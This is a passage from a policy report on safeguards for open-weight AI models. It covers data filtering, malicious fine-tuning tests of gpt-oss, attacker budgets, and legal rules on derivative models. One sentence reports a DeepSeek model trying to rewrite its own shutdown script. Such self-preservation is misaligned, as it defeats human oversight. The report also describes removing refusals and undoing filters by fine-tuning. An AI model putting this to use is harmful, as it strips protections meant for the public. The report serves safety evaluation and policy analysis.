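They filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version of the method, the model could still read those tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the stricter version, a blank marker replaced them.

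With the stricter version, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to cutting computing by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse outside biology and medicine. They were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, which eases a worry that a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it.

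Token filtering looks less impressive once someone fine-tunes the model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text it took to make filtered models predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion weights, it took 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering.

They got further by also training the model against the subject. Ordinary training changes the weights θ by

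θ → θ − η × g_ordinary

where g_ordinary is the gradient on the filtered data and η sets the size of the step. After every 50 such steps, DETER adds one in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that the filter took out:

θ → θ + c × η × g_medical

The plus sign makes the model worse at medical text, and c sets the strength of this effect. The real training software adjusts both steps in more complicated ways. With this addition, the largest model lasted for 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as long as with filtering alone. That is only 0.01 percent of the text used in its original training, and an attacker eventually undid every method in the study.

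These counts are far below the 305 million tokens in the main experiment, probably in part because a model can learn the vocabulary and style of medical articles much faster than the facts it needs for an exam.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering fails if the filter misses too much. Several groups have therefore tried to let a model learn the dangerous subject in one small part of the network, which the developer deletes before release. Shilov, Cloud and their co-authors set aside 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. They treated three kinds of text differently:

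- Text labelled as dangerous could change only the weights in the set-aside part.
- For some text labelled as safe, they switched that part off, so that the model learned to manage without it.
- All remaining text, including dangerous text that nobody had labelled, could change every weight.

Unlabelled text was less of a problem than one might expect because, once the set-aside part of the model had begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changed that part too. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the set-aside part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount.

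A model trained on Wikipedia, with its biology knowledge then deleted, resisted later fine-tuning to restore that knowledge about as well as a model trained on strictly filtered data. The method made training on general knowledge about 5 or 6 percent less efficient. The largest model tested had only 254 million weights.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, GRAM, on models of up to 5 billion weights. Each model had a separate module for each of four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module worked nearly as well as filtering when every text was labelled, and much better when half of the labels were missing. In the latter case, a filtered model predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as a full model did after 85 percent of its training, while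 a GRAM model with those modules removed did only as well as a full model after 60 percent.

One training run can therefore produce both a restricted model to publish and a full model for vetted customers. A company that did this would still have to protect the full model from theft.

It is harder to move knowledge once a model has learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to shift dangerous biology knowledge into removable sections of an already trained model. Deleting those sections left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the biology test score in the rest of the network, until a separate clean-up step removed them. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to larger models, with up to 32 billion weights, but targets unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge.

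### How far ahead of unlearning is it?

Filtering resisted fine-tuning better than unlearning or circuit breaking in each of the experiments below, but its lead varied widely.

| Experiment | Subject removed | Largest model | Fine-tuning needed, compared with a defence added after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Weapons-related biology | 6.9 billion weights | More than 10 times as much |
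| Rosati and colleagues | The same | 6.9 billion | About 6 times as much |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology on Wikipedia | 254 million | About 7 times as much |
| Rathi and Radford, single tokens | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 13 times as much |
| Rathi and Radford, whole documents | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times as much |

In the last row, Rathi and Radford's document filter barely beat unlearning, so it isn't safe to assume that any filter will work. The result depends a great deal on what the filter catches and how the testers measure recovery.

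The effect of filtering on much larger models is also unclear. In several of these studies, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, but the evidence is mixed on whether the missing capability also becomes harder to restore. It did in the protein experiments, but in the *DETER* experiments the amount of text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 130,000 tokens to 100,000, as the models became nine times larger. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. None of these experiments used a model large enough to test that conjecture.

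### Released models with filtered data

The most prominent test of filtering outside the laboratory is OpenAI's gpt-oss, released with open weights in August 2025. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a study that found one form of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. They think the details of the filter may matter, but outsiders can't easily check because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it.

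Filtering is the usual safeguard for open models that specialise in biology. The developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. In earlier work cited by Maiwald and colleagues, Black, Maiwald and others improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how much of the filter's effect the fine-tuning reversed, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

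### Biology and hacking

Filtering seems to work best on a body of specialised facts. Casper and O'Brien's review concludes that removing a whole field of science can give durable protection, while removing toxic text or examples of harmful compliance does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesises that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents. Under the same hypothesis, filtering works less well on rudeness or compliance with harmful requests because these require no precise knowledge.

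Weapons-related biology fits this description fairly well. The experiments show that a developer can remove much of it with little effect on unrelated abilities. Closely related abilities are harder to preserve. In the medical experiments, performance in ordinary biology fell more than performance in other fields.

Hacking knowledge is much harder to separate from ordinary programming knowledge. A programmer who can find and fix a flaw understands much of what an attacker needs to know, and an AI developer can't filter out programming without ruining the model for most of its customers. The review lists filtering in this area as an open question because offensive hacking and defensive security are closely intertwined.

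GRAM's cybersecurity results don't settle the question. Its security data consisted of academic papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such text. Removing the module made the model worse at this, but a model could be poor at predicting academic papers and still be good at breaking into computers. They also warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

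Further training can also build on whatever programming skill remains. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes how an independent team of seven people trained cybersecurity models from existing open-weight models, using 164,269 recorded attempts at coding, security and hardware tasks. The project did not involve filtered models, so it is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that a small group could teach security skills to a capable programming model whose developer had left them out of its training.

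A model may also learn cyberattacks more easily than biological methods from its own attempts, though these studies don't test this. Software can often check automatically whether an attack on a practice system worked, while checking a biological method usually takes a laboratory, materials and time.

Filtering is less effective in both fields when the model is an agent with internet access. The experiment with abstracts is direct evidence that a filtered model can use what it looks up. There is less evidence that a model could work out the missing knowledge for itself. Casper, O'Brien and their co-authors cite research in which models pieced together facts from hints scattered through their training data, but it is unknown whether dangerous abilities emerge this way in practice. Rathi and Radford point out that if a model had to reason its way to the missing knowledge, a classifier would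 have more chances to detect this reasoning. That would help whoever hosts the model, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave the classifier out.

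## How should safeguards be tested before weights are published?

A developer that plans to publish weights learns little from testing only the model it will release, because other people will change that model. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, published in August 2025, the model refused to answer a set of long questions about biological threats and scored zero. OpenAI then fine-tuned a copy to stop refusing and to improve at biology, and the copy scored higher than OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Anyone with the weights and enough skill could produce a similar copy, so the copy's score is the better guide to the risk of publishing the weights.

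Testers often evaluate only the original model, and Hossain and colleagues warn that this can make safeguards look more resilient than they are. Leaving a host's filters on during a test has a similar effect. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. It did so 12 percent of the time with the provider's filters running and 40 percent without them, and the second figure is the relevant one for published weights.

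### What the April bill required of tests

SB 1047 dealt with this problem in its rules for the safety and security protocol. Under the California Legislature's April text, a developer without an exemption had to write down, before training, which tests it would run and which results would be good enough to reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. It also had to explain in detail how the tests allowed for:

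- fine-tuning and other changes by outside experts who were trying to bring out dangerous abilities
- a reasonable margin for safety, which the bill did not define
- the possibility that someone could use the model to create another model with hazardous capabilities

The description of the tests had to be detailed enough for third parties to repeat them. Publishing that much detail would also show others how to bring out a dangerous ability. But the bill required the developer only to give its protocol to the Frontier Model Division, not to publish it, so trusted outsiders could have repeated the tests in confidence.

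*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must examine the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

### Choosing the harm, the attacker and the budget

A sound test starts with a specific harm and a specific kind of attacker, such as a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. If the developer names only "misuse", its staff will tend to run whatever tests they already have and produce a report with dozens of scores, none of which would clearly have led the developer to withhold the weights.

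Next, the developer sets a budget for the attacker in money, data and skill. There is no standard set of budgets, but three levels might look like this:

| Attacker | Computing | Data | Skill | What the testers should try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Under $100 | Examples anyone can download | Can follow instructions | Removing refusals |
| Small technical group | $10,000 to $100,000 | Public research, selected by someone who understands it | Has fine-tuned models before | Removing refusals and teaching the model more about the subject |
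| Well-funded team | $1 million or more | Material written by paid experts | Professional AI engineers | All of this, plus long training with software tools |

A common mistake is to count only the computing an attack needs. To undo a data filter, for example, an attacker may find it much harder to get suitable text than to get enough computing. A report that gives the hours of computing but doesn't mention data or staff has probably made this mistake, and may make the attack look much easier than it is. The opposite error is to assume that the attacker can't fine-tune at all, which leaves the main danger of open weights out of the test.

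### Changing the model and measuring the result

A capable team then modifies the model within the budget. The usual problem is weak attacks, which can make a model look safe only because its testers gave up early. Two warning signs are a score that was still rising when training stopped and a result that changes a lot when the testers repeat the attack with slightly different settings. The developer's own staff may also be reluctant to find a reason to cancel a launch, so it helps to involve outsiders.

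When the team tests the modified model for dangerous abilities, it has to distinguish questions the model refuses from questions it can't answer. If a low score comes mostly from refusals, the team learns almost nothing about what the model knows. The team should also test general ability, because a clumsy attack can damage the model and make it look less dangerous than it would after a better attack.

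Tests that track the real danger are harder to find, because exam questions measure only knowledge. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe an effort to test whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities rather than whether it knows biology. In April 2026 their organisation, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's fixed question sets, but the results were less conclusive on tasks it had to carry out as an agent. Once every leading model beats the experts on a test, that test can no longer show which of them is safe to publish.

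### Comparing and deciding

The developer then compares its modified model with the models people can already use. The comparison is fair only if those models receive the same treatment. If the testers fine-tune only the new model, they will overstate what the release adds. If they compare it with a hosted model but ignore the host's safeguards, they can understate what the release adds.

Finally, the developer compares the scores with a threshold it set beforehand. Without one, a company that has spent a year on a model can nearly always find a reason to call the results acceptable. An outsider can check for this by testing whether the published criteria and scores predict the decision.

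A safety margin is necessary partly because test scores are noisy. Suppose a test has 52 questions and the modified model has a 30 percent chance of answering each correctly. It would score between roughly 18 and 42 percent in 95 out of 100 runs. If the threshold were 36 percent, a single score of 30 percent would not reliably show that the model's true accuracy was below it.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

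OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the best-known attempt at these steps before a release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method "malicious fine-tuning". They tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 117 billion weights, for dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking. OpenAI also tracked models' ability to speed up AI research, but the researchers thought a little extra training was unlikely to make much difference there.

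They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, access to specialist data and a computing budget that could reach seven figures in dollars, but who could not train an equally good model from scratch. That last assumption depends more on skill than on money, because the training itself may also cost a seven-figure sum. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

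The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers as it attempts tasks. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. Then they trained one copy on biology with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises with a browser and a command line.

The threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its hosted model o3 below that level, so the team used o3 as a baseline. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from it with jailbreaks.

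### The biology results

OpenAI ran four main biology tests on the modified model.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Sensitive knowledge about each stage of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is rarely written down | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two |
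| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54%; the median expert scored 42% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts |

The modified gpt-oss was better at answering questions than at working out why an experiment had failed. It did worse than o3 on three of the four tests. On tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues found it one point ahead of o3, but the model card reports a higher score for o3. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one, so a gap this small is weak evidence that either model is better.

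The other comparison was with three existing Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The modified gpt-oss generally scored highest, but mostly by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. It clearly beat all three only on TroubleshootingBench. In four further tests run by SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss averaged 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model and about the same as o3.

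OpenAI had not fine-tuned the Chinese models, and in its own tests it didn't give them a browser, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little. But the open models already available may also have been more dangerous than their scores suggested.

The study also gave a discouraging result about filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Wallace and colleagues thought an attacker might therefore gain little from adding the data back, but they did not test this.

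### The hacking results

Fine-tuning made much less difference to hacking. The team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are security puzzles that involve finding a hidden piece of text, and then tested it on harder ones meant for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and was 3 percentage points below o3's. In five simulated networks, where a model had to link several steps into a complete attack, no model succeeded without help.

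The released gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so removing its refusals did not improve its performance. It failed mostly because of weaknesses in general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too soon. It had already been trained extensively in such skills, so a little more training on security puzzles was unlikely to fix those weaknesses.

A real attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of repeated attempts with the formula

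chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α (alpha) measures how independent the attempts are. If p is 10 percent and the attempts are fully independent (α = 1), 12 attempts succeed at least once about 72 percent of the time. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, the figure is only 31 percent. Fitting the formula to their data, the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but it would be risky against a live system whose owner might notice.

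### What the outside reviewers objected to

Before release, OpenAI sought outside comments on its method from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, whose questions the model could not have seen online.

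OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations:

- Running every test with software that picks the best of several attempts. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little gain from doing more.
- Dropping ProtocolQA from the threshold, because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap.
- Measuring how much an open model could add by answering only what closed models refuse. OpenAI said its closed models rarely refused these mostly harmless test questions, so the result would show little.

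The dispute about ProtocolQA was important because, as METR (2025) pointed out, o3 had already beaten the expert scores on OpenAI's other three biology tests. Much of the case for rating models like o3 below "High" therefore seemed to depend on one imperfect test.

METR's main remaining objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for its "High" capability threshold and had described the decision as "holistic". When METR raised this again, OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. Setting thresholds in advance is good practice, but outsiders can't check whether the company kept to them without seeing them.

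METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft, though it said its conclusions did not change.

### The decision to publish

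OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the dangerous biological abilities of open models. It published the weights on 5 August 2025.

The decision was defensible on the evidence OpenAI released. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI modified the model with some of the best training software in the world, and the modified model still failed at practical laboratory problems and complete cyberattacks. The conclusion about biology is less secure, because OpenAI kept the threshold secret and the model had passed the expert mark on one of the four tests.

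### An estimate for one date

Wallace and colleagues estimated the worst that a skilled attacker could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. Attackers' tools will improve even though the weights stay the same. The researchers ran the model with fairly basic software, and they acknowledged that better systems for dividing up work or tracking progress could raise its scores. An attacker can add such software to an old model at any time.

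Computing also gets cheaper. If its price halved every year, an attack that cost $4 million at release would cost $500,000 three years later, which many more people could afford. Someone else may also pay for the expensive retraining. METR noted that OpenAI's scenario left out the possibility that a biology start-up heavily retrains gpt-oss for honest purposes and then publishes the result. An attacker could start from that model.

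The comparison with other models also goes out of date quickly. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. As open models improve, a developer can publish a more dangerous model and still truthfully say that it adds little risk. If each new open model scores 3 points more than the best existing one on a test of dangerous ability, the best open model will score 15 points more after five releases, although no single developer took a large step. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended considering the absolute risk as well as the marginal risk.

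### How developers tested open models in 2026

The American company Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of its Inkling model on 15 July 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Its testing broadly resembled OpenAI's. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, outside testing and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. *Inkling-NVFP4*, the company's download page for one version of the model, adds that it tested copies with their refusals suppressed.

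Four outside organisations got early access to Inkling itself, a more direct role than outsiders had in most of OpenAI's study. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users.

Inkling's results in the company's internal tests were in line with those of existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond theirs. That is reassuring only if the existing models are acceptable, and the company acknowledged that such a finding is "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound might make harmful abilities easier to use. This was sensible, because OpenAI had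 counted gpt-oss's restriction to text as a limit on its usefulness in a laboratory.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews reports that a model now needs one approval for use on DeepSeek's own servers and another for release as open weights. DeepSeek will decide on an open release by comparing the model with the strongest open model available and with leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the document as a framework for future releases, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's or Thinking Machines Lab's tests of finished models.

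DeepSeek's separate approvals improve on a single decision because a model can be safe enough to host but not to publish. The value of its comparison with closed models will depend on how DeepSeek accounts for their safeguards. If a closed model has a dangerous ability but its host reliably blocks its use, publishing an open model with the same ability still makes that ability much easier to get.

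### Turning the results into a safety case

A developer can bring such results together in a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them. For published weights, the argument needs at least four claims:

1. An attacker with the stated budget cannot raise the model's dangerous ability above a stated level.
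2. The tests measure that ability well enough to be trusted.
3. Ability at that level would not create an unreasonable risk of serious harm.
4. These claims will remain true for as long as people are likely to use the weights.

OpenAI's study supports the first claim fairly well. It gives some support to the second, though most of its tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous work. Outsiders can't properly assess the third without seeing the thresholds, and the fourth has the least support because the study measured ability on one date.

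A safety case can make the margin for safety explicit by requiring that

worst score found + allowance for noise + allowance for stronger attacks + allowance for later progress < threshold

Suppose the modified model scores 38 percent on a test, well below the threshold of 54 percent. If the developer adds 6 points for noise, 5 for attacks its team didn't think of and 8 for two years of better tools, the total is 57 percent and the model fails. The allowances are guesses, but writing them down lets a reviewer challenge each one.

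The developer can replace some of the guesses with evidence by releasing the model in stages. Casper and colleagues recommend research on giving people partial access first, so that a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines Lab suggests possible stages such as monitored access, fine-tuning on the developer's servers and early access for vetted defenders. A few months of hosted use could show whether customers find abilities that the testers missed. It would be weaker evidence about attackers, who may wait to misuse the model until they can download the weights and avoid monitoring.

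## Who answers for a harmful model built from someone else's?

The April 2024 text of SB 1047 would have made a developer that published its model's weights responsible for every copy, however much someone else had changed it. Later drafts shifted responsibility to whoever fine-tuned the model, but only if they did so on a very large scale.

### How responsibility moved

Under California's SB 1047, the original developer's duties covered derivative models from early on. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes these duties in the bill's 20 March version, and the California Legislature kept them in April. The bill's definition of a derivative excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. If a rival had trained a published model for ten times as long as the original developer had, the original developer would still have had the main duties.

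Under the 5 June version of the bill, a model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used in its original training. *SB 1047 is weakened*, an essay on LessWrong, called this "The Big Fix". Later that month, the Assembly committee's amendments replaced the percentage with a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much became the developer of a new covered model. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, this lowered the limit from 25 percent of the original computing power to 3 percent, but for one trained with 10^26 FLOP it made little difference.

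In August the drafters added that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million. Calvin explained that one person had to do all of that fine-tuning, because people who download a model may not know how much it has already had. He expected existing legal principles to stop people from splitting up a run to stay under the limit. But companies often build on each other's work without planning to avoid the limit. If five companies each spent $3 million improving the same model, one after another, they would spend a total of $15 million and none of them would become its developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that 7 percent of downloads went to models that people had adapted at least twice.

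### How much fine-tuning fits under the threshold

The threshold is far above what it takes to change a model's behaviour. For large language models, the European Commission (2025) estimates the computing used in training as

6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 200,000 tokens, roughly the point at which OpenAI said its models' behaviour starts to change, therefore takes

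6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^5) = 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP

That is one 250-millionth of the threshold. One H100 chip running at half its top speed could do that much computation in about four minutes, at a cost of 14 cents if the chip rents for $2 an hour, although a model that size needs the memory of several chips. To reach the threshold, someone would have to train the same model on 50 trillion tokens, nearly four times the leaked figure for GPT-4's original training.

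Adding knowledge or skill takes more computing than changing behaviour, but both fall below the threshold. The table uses the same model and assumptions about chips and prices.

| Fine-tuning | Computing | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens, enough to start changing behaviour | 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP | 250 million times |
| 305 million tokens, as in the main attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* | 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP | 160,000 times |
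| $9 million of computing, near the top of the budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 times |

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the original developer would have to guarantee a model's safety through fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original computing power, and commented, "It is not clear that this is possible." The committee overstated the duty, since the bill asked for reasonable safeguards rather than a guarantee, but its doubt was justified because no defence has reliably survived even the cheapest fine-tuning. The committee's remedy was to let a state agency update the threshold as evidence came in.

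A much lower threshold would have put the duties on hobbyists, who can't afford to test a model properly and may be anonymous. The original developer can at least try cheap modifications itself before it publishes the model. Holding it responsible is harder to justify when someone else spends $9 million on retraining, because much of the danger may then come from that person's data and skill. The word "materially" in the August text partly dealt with this by excusing a developer whose model had made no real difference. People who fine-tuned below the threshold could still face criminal charges or negligence claims under other laws.

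### A gap in the August definition

The California Legislature's final text listed four kinds of derivative: an unmodified copy, a copy with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning", a fine-tuned copy, and a copy combined with other software. A fine-tuned copy qualified only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $100 was neither a derivative nor a new covered model.

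This would have had odd results. Removing a model's refusals by editing the weights directly, without further training, would arguably have produced a derivative, but removing them by cheap fine-tuning would not. The category would also have shrunk as computing prices fell. At $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $34 million, so only fine-tuning that cost between $10 million and $34 million would have produced a derivative. Once prices had fallen by about 70 percent, no fine-tuned copy could have met both conditions.

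It was almost certainly a drafting mistake. The June definition had no minimum cost, and the drafters seem to have copied the condition from the definition of a covered model, where it makes sense. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi also took the original developer to be responsible for fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. California's courts can depart from a law's literal wording to avoid an absurd result, and this would have been a good case for doing so.

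Even on the literal reading, a careless developer could have been held liable. The safeguard duty applied to the original model too, and the attorney general could have argued that publishing that model had materially enabled the harm. The developer's protocol also had to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning regardless of how much it cost.

### The EU's one-third rule

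The EU's AI Act puts a developer's duties on the "provider" of a model but doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models.

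The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same data takes more computing for a larger model, so a fixed limit would catch smaller changes to large models. It also reasoned that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. A modifier who exceeds the limit generally has to document only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and then assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

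For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit is one third of that, 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This is close to California's limit, and cheap fine-tuning falls just as far below it. The European Commission expected few modifications to reach its limit at first. Since the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could argue that someone who removed a model's refusals for a few dollars had significantly changed its systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that it would not, because the FAQ limits the rule to "exceptional circumstances" in which the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

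Below the limit, the original provider still has a duty to reduce systemic risk. It can avoid becoming the provider in the EU by clearly excluding the EU market when it releases the model. If another company nevertheless builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider.

### Is a distilled model a derivative?

The April text arguably covered distilled models, even though they have their own weights. Its list of derivatives was not exhaustive, and a model trained on another model's answers is not "entirely independently trained". But this argument, if taken too far, would also cover any model trained on web pages that contain some AI-written text.

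The August text probably did not cover distillation, because it listed only copies. A developer still had to consider whether people could use its model to create another covered model. But a distilled model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would not have been a covered model, however dangerous it was.

In the EU, a company that distils someone else's model is presumably the provider of a new model. When it calculates the new model's training compute, it excludes the compute used to train the parent model but includes the compute used to generate the parent's answers, unless those answers are public. Generating the answers takes little compute relative to the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A parent with a trillion weights needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so 10 billion tokens would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2 percent of the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model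 below the threshold as having systemic risk because of its capabilities.

| Text | When the modifier becomes responsible | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 16 April 2024 | Never, for the main duties | Arguably a derivative |
| SB 1047, 5 June 2024 | Above 25 percent of the original computing | Arguably a derivative |
| SB 1047, committee amendments, June 2024 | From 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Probably not a derivative |
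| SB 1047, late August 2024 | From 3 × 10^25 FLOP, if it costs over $10 million | Probably not a derivative |
| EU guidelines, July 2025 | Above about a third of the original computing | Presumably a new model with its own provider |

### What a licence can do

Developers could have put the "reasonable requirements" for derivatives in SB 1047's April text into a licence. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that licences with acceptable-use policies are replacing those that allow any use on Hugging Face. The European Commission accepts that an open-source licence may include proportionate safety terms. However, SB 1047's August text would have voided any licence term that shifted a developer's own liability under the bill to its users.

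OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which lets people share copies with the refusals removed. Google's terms for Gemma 2 forbid "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of refusal removal, altered ten models and published most of them, but withheld the Gemma copies because of those terms. The licence restrained researchers who publish under their own names, but other people had already ignored it and posted altered copies of the same Gemma model on Hugging Face.

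To enforce a licence, a developer has to find and sue the person who broke it, who may be using a pseudonym in another country. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, partly because software rather than a human author sets the numbers. A developer also can't collect much in damages from someone with no money. It has a better chance against a company that sells access to an altered model, because the company has an address and assets to lose.

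### Altered models on hosting sites

Thousands of models with their refusals removed are public. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models on the site, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that the site listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular technique alone, up from about 600 in 2024.

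These totals are hard to compare because the researchers searched in different ways and some counted copies separately, but the number is clearly rising. 10a Labs found that people produced about 89 new originals a month before a tool automated the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Many of these models are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, far below the size SB 1047 was meant to cover. Of 1,643 applications built on such models, 10a Labs classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Security researchers and police have legitimate uses for a model that doesn't refuse.

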